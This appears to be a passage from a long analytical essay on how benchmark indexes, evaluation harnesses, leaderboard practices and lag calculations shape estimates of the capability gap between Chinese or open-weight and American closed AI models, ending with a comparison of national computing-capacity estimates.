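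Artificial Analysis's index is a weighted average. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, describes it as a composite of about ten tests and the most popular benchmark for the gap between open and closed models. He objects that treating the gap as a single distance hides which capabilities the models have. People choose the weights in such an average, and a point gained on an easy test counts as much as a point on an equally weighted hard one. In a fitted index, the data determine how hard each test is, and a good result on a hard test is more informative about a strong model. People still choose which tests to include, and CAISI also sets weights by hand.

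Changing the tests changes the scores even if the models stay the same. When Artificial Analysis replaced several tests in January 2026, the best score fell from 73 to about 50. The firm changed its method again in the autumn. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, published by Tom's Hardware in November 2026, reports a score of 65 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. It also says that Chinese models had fallen slightly further behind on newly added tests, such as one that measures how often a model is likely to make things up. If the gap has grown since the summer, part of that growth could therefore come from the new tests.

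Keeping the tests fixed also makes it hard to tell who leads. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up* calls it a mistake to measure all past models with one set of benchmarks, because every benchmark is a product of its era. Once all the leading models score 97%, a test can no longer show who is ahead. Artificial Analysis can either keep such a test or replace it and lose the comparison with last year's scores.

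### DeepSeek V4 Pro on two sets of tests

DeepSeek released its open-weight model V4 Pro on 24 April 2026, one day after OpenAI released GPT-5.5. A week later CAISI published its own evaluation. On the benchmarks DeepSeek selected and reported, V4 Pro looked about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which had come out about two months earlier. On CAISI's suite, it performed like GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI made both comparisons, using DeepSeek's figures for the first.

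The table shows the percentage of tasks that three models solved on CAISI's nine benchmarks. CAISI gave five domains equal weight and split each domain's weight equally among its benchmarks. The weight column shows what that rule gives each of the nine tests. (CAISI's full fit also included older benchmarks.)

| Domain | Benchmark | Weight | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
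| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 20% | 71 | 46 | 32 |
| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified | 10% | 81 | 79 | 74 |
| Software engineering | PortBench | 10% | 78 | 60 | 44 |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 10% | 79 | 72 | 74 |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 10% | 96 | 91 | 90 |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 20% | 79 | 63 | 46 |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 6.7% | 100 | 92 | 97 |
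| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 6.7% | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 6.7% | 99 | 94 | 96 |

DeepSeek nearly matches GPT-5.5 in mathematics and comes within six points on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Most of its lag comes from three other tests, on each of which it trails by 33 to 39 points: ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles), PortBench (rewriting a software tool in another programming language) and CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges). These three tests carry half the weight, because abstract reasoning and cyber each have only one benchmark while mathematics has three.

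On CAISI's scale, GPT-5.5 has 1,260 points and DeepSeek has 800, each give or take 28. The 460-point difference means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task are about 14 times DeepSeek's. If DeepSeek has a 10% chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 has a 61% chance. GPT-5.5's chance rises to 93% when DeepSeek's is 50%, and to 99% when DeepSeek's is 90%.

GPT-5.5 solved every problem on OTIS-AIME-2025, so its odds there can't be compared with DeepSeek's. On the other eight benchmarks, the odds ratios calculated from the raw scores are all below 14, and the largest, on the hacking test, is about 5. The ratios are this low partly because each benchmark mixes easy and hard tasks. Suppose DeepSeek solves 90% of the easy half of a test and 1% of the hard half, for a score of 45.5%. A model with 14 times the odds on every task would solve 99% of the easy half and 12% of the hard half, for a score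 of about 56%. A reader who saw only the overall scores would think the two models were close.

How much do CAISI's weights matter? A plain average of the scores gives a rough idea, although CAISI itself fits an IRT model instead.

| What counts equally | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine benchmarks | 86.6 | 76.9 | 72.1 |
| All five domains | 83.1 | 70.7 | 63.1 |
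| Four domains, without abstract reasoning | 84.1 | 72.7 | 67.3 |
| Natural sciences and mathematics only | 92.9 | 87.6 | 89.2 |

DeepSeek trails GPT-5.5 by 14 points if every benchmark counts equally and by 20 if every domain does. Neither rule is obviously wrong. Since DeepSeek ties with GPT-5.5 on one test and trails on the other eight, no positive weights can put it ahead. But its rank against Opus 4.6 depends on the weights, because DeepSeek scores higher on FrontierScience and all three mathematics tests. A university that wanted help with science and mathematics could rank DeepSeek higher, while a security agency would choose Opus 4.6.

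DeepSeek does better on price, although the result depends on the unit. CAISI compared it with GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model that was neither much weaker on public tests nor much more expensive per token (a token is a short chunk of text). DeepSeek charged $1.74 for a million tokens of new input, more than twice OpenAI's $0.75, but $3.48 for a million tokens of output, against OpenAI's $4.50. CAISI also compared the cost of tasks that both models solved. DeepSeek was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini's.

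### Can a contestant's government mark the exam?

CAISI is part of the US government, and it is comparing the US with China. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* says CAISI "likely has its own political agenda". It also points out that CAISI's chart shows the gap widening, while the Artificial Analysis Index shows it holding fairly steady.

The disagreement about the trend need not come from bias. CAISI plots odds on a logarithmic scale, which has no ceiling, while Artificial Analysis averages scores, most of which are capped at 100. Fogelson and colleagues showed that the same two developers can appear to diverge on one such scale and converge on the other. Nobody seems to have worked out how much of this disagreement comes from the scale and how much from the choice of tests.

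Neither DeepSeek nor independent researchers can check PortBench for flawed tasks, because CAISI wrote the benchmark itself and keeps it private. The ARC-AGI-2 questions are also non-public, but they come from the ARC Prize Foundation, which is not part of the government. Keeping questions secret is useful because it prevents developers from training models on them.

DeepSeek had no access to PortBench, one of the tests CAISI used, so it can't have left that test out to hide a low score. It could still have tuned its model for well-known public tests. V4 Pro scored 74% on the public SWE-Bench Verified and only 44% on PortBench, though both test software engineering. But GPT-5.4 mini, an American model, scored almost the same, with 73% and 41%. PortBench seems to be a harder test that separates middling models from the best ones, so DeepSeek's low score on it is weak evidence that the company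 gamed the public tests.

One of CAISI's two replies to the charge of bias is that it committed to the overall suite in advance, so it did not pick benchmarks after seeing the results. That answers the suspicion of cherry-picking for the overall score, but not for the chart that CAISI printed beside DeepSeek's own figures. According to its caption, that chart shows suite benchmarks on which DeepSeek lags.

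Second, CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's own result on GPQA-Diamond, which suggests that it installed and configured the model correctly. But GPQA-Diamond only requires a model to answer questions. On PortBench and the hacking test, a model works through many steps as an agent, with tools and a limited token budget. CAISI gave all models the same agent software, which may have suited some models better than others, and reproducing the GPQA result doesn't rule that out. The hacking score, which carries a fifth of the weight, has a further weakness because CAISI estimated it from a subset of the tasks.

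Epoch AI used different methods from CAISI and reached nearly the same result, which is the best reason to believe it. Epoch gives DeepSeek V4 Pro an ECI score of 149.2, with a 90% interval from 147.5 to 151.2, almost level with GPT-5 at 150. Opus 4.6 scores 155.0 and GPT-5.4 scores 156.5, both well above DeepSeek's interval. The claim that V4 Pro was roughly level with those two models is therefore true on DeepSeek's selection of tests but false on two broader selections. Epoch also puts another Chinese model, Kimi K2.6, slightly ahead of V4 Pro at 151.0, although their intervals overlap. CAISI had described V4 Pro only as the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated.

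In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) tested another Chinese open-weight model and placed it level with GPT-5.2. Epoch's scores again roughly agree, at 152.0 for GLM-5.2 and 153.3 for GPT-5.2. Z.ai, the developer, had rated the model higher, placing its coding capability roughly between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Opus 4.8 scored 61%.

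By then CAISI had dropped abstract reasoning from its suite, along with ARC-AGI-2, where DeepSeek had trailed GPT-5.5 by 33 points. It had also added a second hacking test, ExploitBench. The commitment to a fixed suite therefore protects against cherry-picking within one evaluation, but it doesn't make scores from May and July strictly comparable.

Some of the settings in the July report favoured the Chinese model and others the American ones. For the mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt supplied by Z.ai, which asked for an explanation, a short answer and a confidence level. Scores were 5 to 10% lower without it. On one of those tests, SMT 2025, the best and worst of five leading models were only four points apart, so the wording of a prompt could matter more than the choice of model. CAISI's use of Z.ai's prompt counts against the idea that it sets out to make Chinese models look bad.

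On the other hand, CAISI ran the capability tests on versions of GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview with the developers' outer layer of safeguards switched off. With those safeguards on, the publicly available versions may refuse some hacking tasks. CAISI wanted to measure the most each model could do, which is sensible for judging what American laboratories have built. But a customer choosing between GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 for security work would get a weaker GPT-5.5 than the one in the table.

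Evaluators' own figures for the same model can also shift a little. CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on ExploitBench on 8 July. Two weeks later, *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint report by CAISI and the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), gave it 24%. The report bases Kimi K3's overall cyber score on ExploitBench alone, which has 41 tasks, so the score has a wide margin of error.

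### One model, two harnesses

A model's score can depend heavily on the *harness*, the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions during a test. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation published two results for OpenAI's new model on the same day, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC-AGI-3 puts a model in unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which humans can solve. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness, which is the same for every developer. It scored 99.9% with a second harness that used context-management features designed by OpenAI.

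Context management determines how much of its earlier work a model still has access to. A model that explores an environment for a long time produces more text than fits in its context window, so it may lose the record of what it has already tried unless the software saves the right information.

OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3", but ARC Prize treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with other models. In July, ARC Prize had scored Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 30.2%, so OpenAI's lead over that model is about 32 points on the like-for-like figure. Using the score behind OpenAI's claim would give a lead of 70 points, but would credit the model with work done by OpenAI's software.

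The right harness depends on the purpose. People who use GPT-6 Astra through OpenAI's products may also get its context management, so 99.9% could be a better guide to what they can achieve. The Standard harness is better for judging which laboratory has trained the more capable model, although even a neutral harness may happen to suit one model more than another.

The same problem affects tests that developers run themselves. CAISI warns that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in instructions, agent software and token budgets. A company could compare its model's score from its own setup with CAISI's score for a rival's model, and appear to lead only because the setups differed, even though both scores were genuine.

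Rescaling scores adds to the confusion. Stanford HAI reports in one place that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 77.2% on SWE-Bench Verified in 2025, and in another that performance on the benchmark reached "close to 100%" that year. The second passage expresses scores as a share of human performance.

In February 2025, OpenAI employees disputed a chart from Elon Musk's company xAI that showed its Grok 3 models beating OpenAI's o3-mini-high on AIME 2025, a mathematics contest. They complained that the chart included Grok's scores with 64 attempts per problem but left out o3-mini-high's, TechCrunch reported in *Did xAI lie about Grok 3's benchmarks?* (2025). When each model got one attempt per problem, o3-mini-high scored higher than both Grok models. An xAI co-founder replied that OpenAI had published misleading charts of its own.

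Taking the most common of the 64 answers can raise a score a lot. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a problem 40% of the time and each of six different wrong answers 10% of the time. It will fail most single attempts, but over 64 attempts the right answer will almost certainly be the most common, so the model will nearly always get credit. If one wrong answer comes up 50% of the time instead, the model will usually fail however many attempts it gets.

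The method rewards models that give the right answer more often than any single wrong answer, and it takes 64 times as much computation. Measuring this is legitimate if all the models get the same number of attempts. Epoch AI has since scored Grok 3 mini at 141.0 and o3-mini at 141.5, with intervals that overlap almost completely, so the lead the two companies were arguing over was probably very small.

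### Private testing on Arena

Arena's visitors vote on the models, and every model gets the same kind of visitor, which protects Arena from some of these tricks. Developers can still choose which version of a model to enter. In April 2025 Meta announced that its Llama 4 Maverick model had a rating that put it in second place, but the rated version was an experimental one that Meta had tuned for conversation. When Arena tested the version that people could download, it came 32nd.

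Stanford HAI notes that Meta was also accused of training Llama 4 on test questions, which Meta disputed. On the ECI, the downloadable Maverick has 133.0 points, about the same as DeepSeek-V3, which was more than three months older. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was leading Arena at the time, has 144.6. Meta's claim to second place therefore relied on a model that was better at pleasing voters than the one it released.

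Singh and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, argued that the problem went beyond one release. Arena let some companies test several versions privately and publish only the best result, and they counted 27 private versions from Meta before Llama 4's release. Even if all 27 had been equally good, some would have received luckier votes than others. If the typical error in each rating was 10 points, the highest-rated one would appear about 20 points better than it was. Van den Steen's laboratories overrate the research plans they choose for the same reason.

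Errors due to luck should fade as a published model collects more votes, but gains from adapting to Arena's voters persist. Singh and colleagues also found that large companies got more of Arena's data than others, and that training on such data improved performance on tests derived from Arena. Stanford HAI writes that a model's standing may partly reflect "adaptation to the platform" rather than general capability. Arena's operators disputed parts of the study by Singh and colleagues.

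Some practices have since changed. Arena revised its rules after the Llama 4 affair and said that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was a customised version. The ratings Stanford used in 2026 correct for style, which reduces the advantage a model can gain from longer answers and more elaborate formatting. ARC Prize published both of GPT-6 Astra's scores and stated which one was comparable with other models' scores. However, Stanford HAI found that the most capable models are now among the least transparent, and that independent testers sometimes get lower scores than developers report.

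Small advantages also matter more than they used to. In Stanford's previous annual report, the top four models on Arena spanned about 97 points, so an extra 20 points would rarely have changed who was first. By March 2026, Anthropic had 1,503 points, xAI 1,495, Google 1,494 and OpenAI 1,481. An extra 20 points would have put either xAI or Google ahead of Anthropic, and would have brought OpenAI within two points of it.

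## Months ahead or behind: how a lag is calculated

Points and percentages mean little to most people, so evaluators often convert them into time. To do this, they have to choose an index, a subject, a rule for matching models and a date to count from. For Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July 2026, one analyst calculated lags ranging from about a month and a half to eleven months from public scores.

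### Looking back and looking forward

The *backward-looking lag* is how long ago the leader reached the capability that the follower has now. The *forward-looking lag* is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current capability. An analyst can work out the first from past scores, while the second requires a forecast.

Suppose the leader gains 14 points a year on some index, the follower gains 10, and the follower is now 7 points behind. The leader was at the follower's level half a year ago, so the backward-looking lag is 6 months. The follower needs seven tenths of a year to gain 7 points, so the forward-looking lag is 8.4 months. If both sides keep a steady pace,

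backward-looking lag = gap ÷ leader's speed

forward-looking lag = gap ÷ follower's speed

The two are equal only if both sides move equally fast. If the follower is faster, the forward-looking lag is the shorter one.

When the follower reaches the leader's current score 8.4 months from now, the backward-looking lag will be 8.4 months. A forward-looking lag is therefore a forecast of a later backward-looking one.

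The backward-looking lag depends only on when the leader passed the follower's present level, so the leader's later progress doesn't affect it. If an American laboratory doubled its best score tomorrow, China's backward-looking lag would grow by one day, just as it would if the American score stayed the same.

### Kimi K3's scores

Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was by far the largest open-weight model. It came third on the Artificial Analysis Index, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but its results on individual tests were very uneven.

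| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|
| Arena's frontend coding board (points) | 1,679 | 1,631 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (expert-level mathematics) | about 39% | close to 90% |
| ExploitBench (turning software flaws into attacks) | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| "The Last Ones" (average step reached in a 32-step network attack) | 17 | 28.5 |

The first two rows come from The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*. No Chinese model had led the frontend board before K3. By Arena's usual formula, a 48-point lead means voters would prefer K3's work to Fable 5's about 57% of the time.

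The ExploitBench figures are from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, which reports on a joint assessment by the British and American government evaluators, UK AISI and CAISI. They found that K3 never achieved the most serious kind of exploit, which lets an attacker run any code on the target, in 41 tasks, while the most capable models achieved it in 20 on average. K3 did complete the whole simulated network attack in one of its ten attempts. The two best models in earlier tests had done so in six and seven out of ten.

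Moonshot's own announcement covered 35 benchmarks. K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. The list included no cyber tests and very little mathematics, which turned out to be two of K3's weakest subjects.

### From scores to months

In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the independent blogger scaling01 (2026) converted K3's scores into lags soon after the model's launch. Epoch had not yet given K3 an ECI score, so the blogger estimated a preliminary one from early test results.

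| Index | Direction | Method | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | Backward | Nearest models | 1.2 to 1.6 (middle estimate 1.5) |
| Artificial Analysis | Backward | Fitted trends | 2.9 |
| Preliminary ECI | Backward | Nearest models | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| Preliminary ECI | Backward | Fitted trends | 6.1 |
| Preliminary ECI | Forward | Moonshot's own trend | 8.6 |
| Preliminary ECI | Forward | Z.ai's own trend | 8.8 |
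| Preliminary ECI | Forward | Trend of all leading Chinese models | 11.0 |

The nearest-model method compares K3's release date with those of the American models that scored just below and just above it. On the Artificial Analysis Index, these were Opus 4.8, released 49 days before K3, and Fable 5, released 37 days before. Dividing by the length of an average month gives lags of 1.6 and 1.2 months. K3's score was closer to Opus 4.8's, so the middle estimate is 1.5 months.

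The blogger calculated an ECI score of 155.5 for K3, between the scores of GPT-5.3-Codex, released on 5 February, and GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March. These models came out 161 and 133 days before K3, or 5.3 and 4.4 months. K3 scored only just above GPT-5.3-Codex, so 5.3 months is the better estimate of its lag.

This method depends heavily on when laboratories happen to release models. The alternative is to fit a curve to each country's records and measure how far apart in time the two curves are. scaling01 prefers fitted trends because they show whether the lag is growing or shrinking, but admits they also smooth over a real break in the trend, which could be unfair to K3. Several more Chinese models would have to do as well as K3 before the curve moved much.

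On both indexes, using the trend instead of the nearest model adds about a month to the estimated lag. Switching from Artificial Analysis to the ECI adds more than three months, so the choice of index matters more here than the choice of method. Agents and short coding problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis Index by weight, according to scaling01, and K3 does well on both. Before the early test results came in, the blogger used the usual relation between the two indexes to predict K3's ECI score from its Artificial Analysis score. K3 scored nearly three points below the predicted 158.3.

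The indexes also lead to opposite forecasts. If the trends continue, Chinese models will overtake American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis Index, but never on the ECI.

K3's preliminary ECI score also has a wide margin of error, with a 90% interval from 153.9 to 158.2. In the scores Epoch published that spring, the bottom of this interval is about level with GPT-5.2, from 11 December 2025, and the top is level with GPT-5.5, from 23 April 2026. Matching K3 to those models gives lags of 7.1 and 2.8 months. These figures are rough because Epoch's scores shift a little each time it refits the index, but they differ by more than the results of the nearest-model and trend methods do.

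The lag in a single subject can fall outside all of these ranges. K3 had no lag in frontend coding, but on FrontierMath it was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old, so its lag in hard mathematics was more than seven months.

The joint cyber assessment doesn't give a lag in months, but other tests allow a rough estimate. The American model GPT-5.5 had scored 40.7% on ExploitBench in an earlier CAISI run. If the two runs are comparable, K3 had not yet reached the level GPT-5.5 had reached 2.8 months before. On the simulated network attack, K3 got six steps further than the Chinese model GLM-5.2, which UK AISI had found to be about level with Opus 4.5, from November 2025. K3's cyber lag was therefore probably between three and eight months.

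In *On Kimi K3*, the commentator thezvi estimated that K3's overall capability was at least four months behind, with six as his median guess. He expected its benchmark results to overstate its capability, partly because Moonshot ran every test at maximum effort, using many more tokens than its rivals typically do.

### Which day the clock starts

The forward-looking figures in the table are the longest, partly because scaling01 counts from the target model's release. The target is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released to selected users on 7 April 2026. The blogger gives it an ECI score of about 161, converted from Anthropic's own version of the index. The Chinese trend line reaches 161 on 7 March 2027, eleven months after Mythos Preview's release.

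By the time K3 came out, 3.3 of those eleven months had passed. The estimate that day of how much longer China would need to reach the level of Mythos Preview should therefore have been 7.7 months, or 5.3 by Moonshot's own trend. The eleven-month figure is a forecast of what the backward-looking lag will be in March 2027.

Mythos Preview also has more than one possible starting date. Anthropic's employees could use a model of that name from 24 February, although it may not have been quite the same model. The public got Fable 5, which has almost the same ECI score, on 9 June.

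| Start of the count | Months until the Chinese trend reaches 161 |
|---|---|
| 24 February 2026, first known use inside Anthropic | 12.4 |
| 7 April 2026, release to selected users | 11.0 |
| 9 June 2026, public release of Fable 5 | 8.9 |

The right date to measure a lag from depends on why it is being measured. A company that buys access to models can only use what is on sale, so it should measure the lag from public release. Someone worried that a laboratory will use its best model to build the next one should measure from when the laboratory's staff first get access.

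Using internal dates only for American models would be unfair, because Moonshot must also have had K3 before announcing it, though nobody outside the company seems to know for how long. If both sides wait equally long before release, the delays cancel out and public dates give the right lag. scaling01 suspects American labs wait longer because they do more safety testing, and thinks this could add another month to the true lag.

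### What the institutions found

Epoch and the two government institutes have published lags of their own, all of them backward-looking.

| Source | Comparison | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models overall, 2023 to 2025 | 7 on average, range 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models overall, January to May 2026 | 4 on average, or 6 by a stricter rule |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro against closed models, cyber | 4 to 7 |
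| CAISI | GLM-5.2 against American models, overall | 6 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 against American models, cyber | 4 |

Epoch AI measured China's lag behind the United States by taking the best Chinese model available on each day and calculating how long it had been since the best American model scored no higher. It treated scores within one ECI point as equal. The longest lag, 14 months, ended in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. At the end of 2025, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, released that April. On Epoch's later scores, Kimi K2.5 passed it in January 2026, nine months after o3's release.

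As thezvi points out, a lag calculated this way grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model appears, and then it drops. Suppose a Chinese model matches a four-month-old American one, and a better Chinese model comes out three months later. The lag grows from four months to seven before it drops, and averages five and a half over that period.

The estimates for K3 all date from its launch, when the lag was at its shortest. Epoch's seven-month figure is an average of short and long lags over time, so K3's 5.3 months on the ECI may be no shorter than usual for a new Chinese record. Thezvi notes that the preliminary score put K3 exactly on the Chinese trend line.

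By September, K3 had fallen from third to ninth on the Artificial Analysis Index, behind new models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

GLM-5.2 came out on 16 June, 6.1 months after GPT-5.2, the model it matched overall in CAISI's tests. In the cyber tests it matched Opus 4.6, which gives a lag of 4.3 months. DeepSeek V4 Pro's overall lag had been eight months, but CAISI changed its test suite before evaluating GLM-5.2, so the drop to six doesn't show that China caught up by two months that spring.

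The cyber estimate is better supported, because two institutes with largely different tests matched GLM-5.2 to the same four-month-old model, Opus 4.6. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AISI gave models 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography and reverse engineering, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 performed as well as Opus 4.6 at all four levels of difficulty.

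UK AISI found a longer lag on simulated network attacks, where GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. This result sets the upper end of UK AISI's range of four to seven months. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse on "The Last Ones", falling below Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months old and had not been at the cyber frontier even when it was new. DeepSeek's lag on that test was therefore more than seven months, so the headline range slightly understates it. UK AISI gives the network attacks less weight because it has fewer of them, and adds that its setup probably underestimated the open models slightly.

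UK AISI measures the lag to find out how long defenders have before anyone can download a model with today's best hacking abilities. That depends on the forward-looking lag, but the institute's estimate of four to seven months is backward-looking. The institute warns that its result does not predict whether open models will repeat the recent jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If those jumps are hard to copy, defenders have longer than seven months.

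### Eight points, four months

Epoch AI's figures for open and closed models show how much a matching rule can affect the calculated lag. Epoch found that the best open-weight model was on average 8 ECI points behind the best closed one between January and May 2026, and reported this as a lag of four months.

Epoch also estimates that the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, 8 points take nearly seven months. Epoch compares the 8 points to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out eight and a half months apart.

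The four-month figure depends on a lenient definition of catching up. ECI scores are estimates, so Epoch recalculated them many times using random resamples of the benchmark results. It counted an open model as having caught up with a closed one if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of these recalculations, even if it scored lower in all the others. When Epoch instead required the best estimate of the open model's score to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag rose to six months.

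The lenient rule has an awkward consequence. The less anyone knows about a new open model, the more its score varies between recalculations, and the more recent the closed model it can beat 5% of the time. Poor data make the lag look shorter. Kimi K2.6, for example, has an ECI score of 151.6, but its 90% interval runs from 148.4 to 159.3, which takes in the score of GPT-5.5. (Epoch compares models within the same recalculation, which removes some of this noise.)

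Four months is best read as the shortest lag consistent with the data, and six or seven months as a better guess at the actual lag. Even that may be too short. Epoch warns that open models tend to do worse on private tests than on the public tests used in the index, and that closed laboratories don't always release their best models.

The remaining difference between six months and seven doesn't necessarily mean that either figure is wrong. The frontier advances in jumps when new models come out, so dividing a gap by the frontier's average speed only roughly estimates how long the frontier took to cover that gap.

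### When months get denser

A lag in months can stay the same while the gap in capability grows, if progress speeds up. In November 2025, UK AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI models can complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months.

A follower exactly six months behind can do what the leader could do six months ago. If the length of tasks the leader can complete doubles every 8 months, the leader can now complete tasks 2^(6/8), or about 1.7, times as long as the follower can. If it doubles every 4.7 months, the same six-month lag means tasks 2^(6/4.7), or about 2.4, times as long.

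A lag can shrink in months while the gap in ability grows. UK AISI reported that open models' cyber lag had fallen from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months. At the midpoints, that is a fall from 8 months to 5.5. When task length doubled every 8 months, the older lag meant the leader could complete tasks twice as long as the follower could. With task length doubling every 4.7 months, the newer lag means the leader can complete tasks about 2.25 times as long.

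This calculation is rough. UK AISI's second estimate covers the period since late 2024, so it partly revises the first estimate rather than only showing that progress sped up. But Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend. Thezvi makes the same point about K3, which he thinks is fewer months behind than earlier Chinese models, "but the months are denser now".

### Open and closed, China and America

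People often treat the lag between open and closed models as the lag between China and the United States. Epoch AI says the two gaps closely resemble each other because nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, while the leading American ones are closed.

Epoch estimated that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to 2025. Its earlier estimate, for almost the same period, put open models only three months behind the frontier. Some of the difference probably comes from the matching rules, but some may be real, because American companies publish open models too. Whenever the best open model is American, the open lag is shorter than China's.

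If Chinese companies stopped publishing their best models, the open lag would grow even while China's laboratories kept pace with America's. Alibaba offers some of its strongest models, such as Qwen 3.6 Max, only through its own service. In spring 2026 this made little difference, because Kimi K2.6, which anyone can download, scored slightly higher on the ECI than Qwen 3.6 Max.

The four-to-seven-month lag that UK AISI measured is a fair guide to China's position only because the two open models it tested, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, are Chinese. The models' country of origin hardly matters to a defender worried about hackers, since an American open model would be just as easy to download.

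### Three percent and nine months

By autumn 2026, reports disagreed about whether the gap was narrowing or widening. In October, Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* described a Bloomberg Intelligence analysis in which the gap fell from 15% earlier in the year to 9% in May and then to 3%. The last figure comes from a single benchmark, LiveBench, on which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's model 83.4. Converting this gap into months requires knowing when an American model first scored 81.1. DeepSeek's model ranked sixth, so several others scored within the same narrow range.

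A month later, Tom's Hardware reported that Chinese models might fall behind by up to nine months. The article cites Mozilla, which in September put open-weight models three to six months behind the frontier, and Epoch, which found a gap of six to seven months between Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5.

The article's nine-month figure, which matches neither of these, is a projection, and the article doesn't say who calculated it. American laboratories have been tightening their defences against distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one, and the US government has made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips elsewhere in Asia. If these measures slow Chinese developers further, the article says, the gap will grow to an estimated nine months from the current three to six. The three-to-six-month figure is Mozilla's, and it compares open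 models with the frontier, not China with America.

Dan Wang's range of six to nine months, published the same month, has the same upper end. A nine-month lag would not be new either. In May, CAISI estimated a lag of eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro, and in early 2024 China's lag on Epoch's index was well over nine months.

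## Compute and talent: counting what each side has to work with

*Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (Qian and Liu, October 2025) credited China with about 39% of the world's "intelligent computing capacity" and the United States with 31%. Six months earlier, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* had placed about 75% of the computing power in its dataset in the United States and 15% in China. China's capacity is about a quarter larger than that of the United States by the first estimate, but a fifth as large by the second.

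### Where the 39% comes from

The figures conflict partly because the first one is old. It describes 2022 and comes from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under China's industry ministry that surveys the world's computing power every year. CAICT's *中国算力发展指数白皮书（2023 年）* (2023) is the edition that gives the 39%. CAICT divides compute into basic (ordinary servers), intelligent (servers with AI chips) and supercomputing.

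The Hindu reported the shares of intelligent compute from the first edition. CAICT's *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index (2022)* (2022) and *先进计算暨算力发展指数蓝皮书（2024年）* (2025) complete the series.

| Year measured | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 52% | 19% |
| 2021 | 45% | 28% |
| 2022 | 39% | 31% |
| 2023 | 33% | 43% |

So by CAICT's own method, the United States overtook China in AI-server computing power in 2023. The computing power of China's AI servers grew 62% that year, to 289 EFLOPS (one EFLOPS is a billion billion calculations per second), but the world total nearly doubled, from 451 to 875. Based on the American shares, US capacity rose from about 140 EFLOPS to 376. Before then, China led only on AI servers. CAICT's totals for all three kinds of compute put the United States one percentage point ahead in 2021 and 2022, and ten points ahead in 2023.

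The edition showing an American lead had already been out for nine months when Qian and Liu quoted the 39%. Even the head of China's National Data Administration ranked the country's intelligent computing capacity second in the world in August 2025, according to Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity ranks second globally* (2025).

I doubt that Qian and Liu, who work at a Beijing university, picked their number because it suited China. Their reference links to the 2021 edition of CAICT's *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index*, which contains the 52% figure, and that figure would have suited China even better.

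 The paper also counts 5,381 American data centres against about 449 Chinese ones, which hardly suggests a search for flattering figures.

### Every server sold, or only the big clusters

An outdated figure can't explain the whole gap, since CAICT's newest shares still put the United States only 1.3 times ahead, not five. The two sources also count different things. CAICT estimates a country's intelligent compute as

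the sum over the last six years of (AI servers shipped that year × average computing power of an AI server that year)

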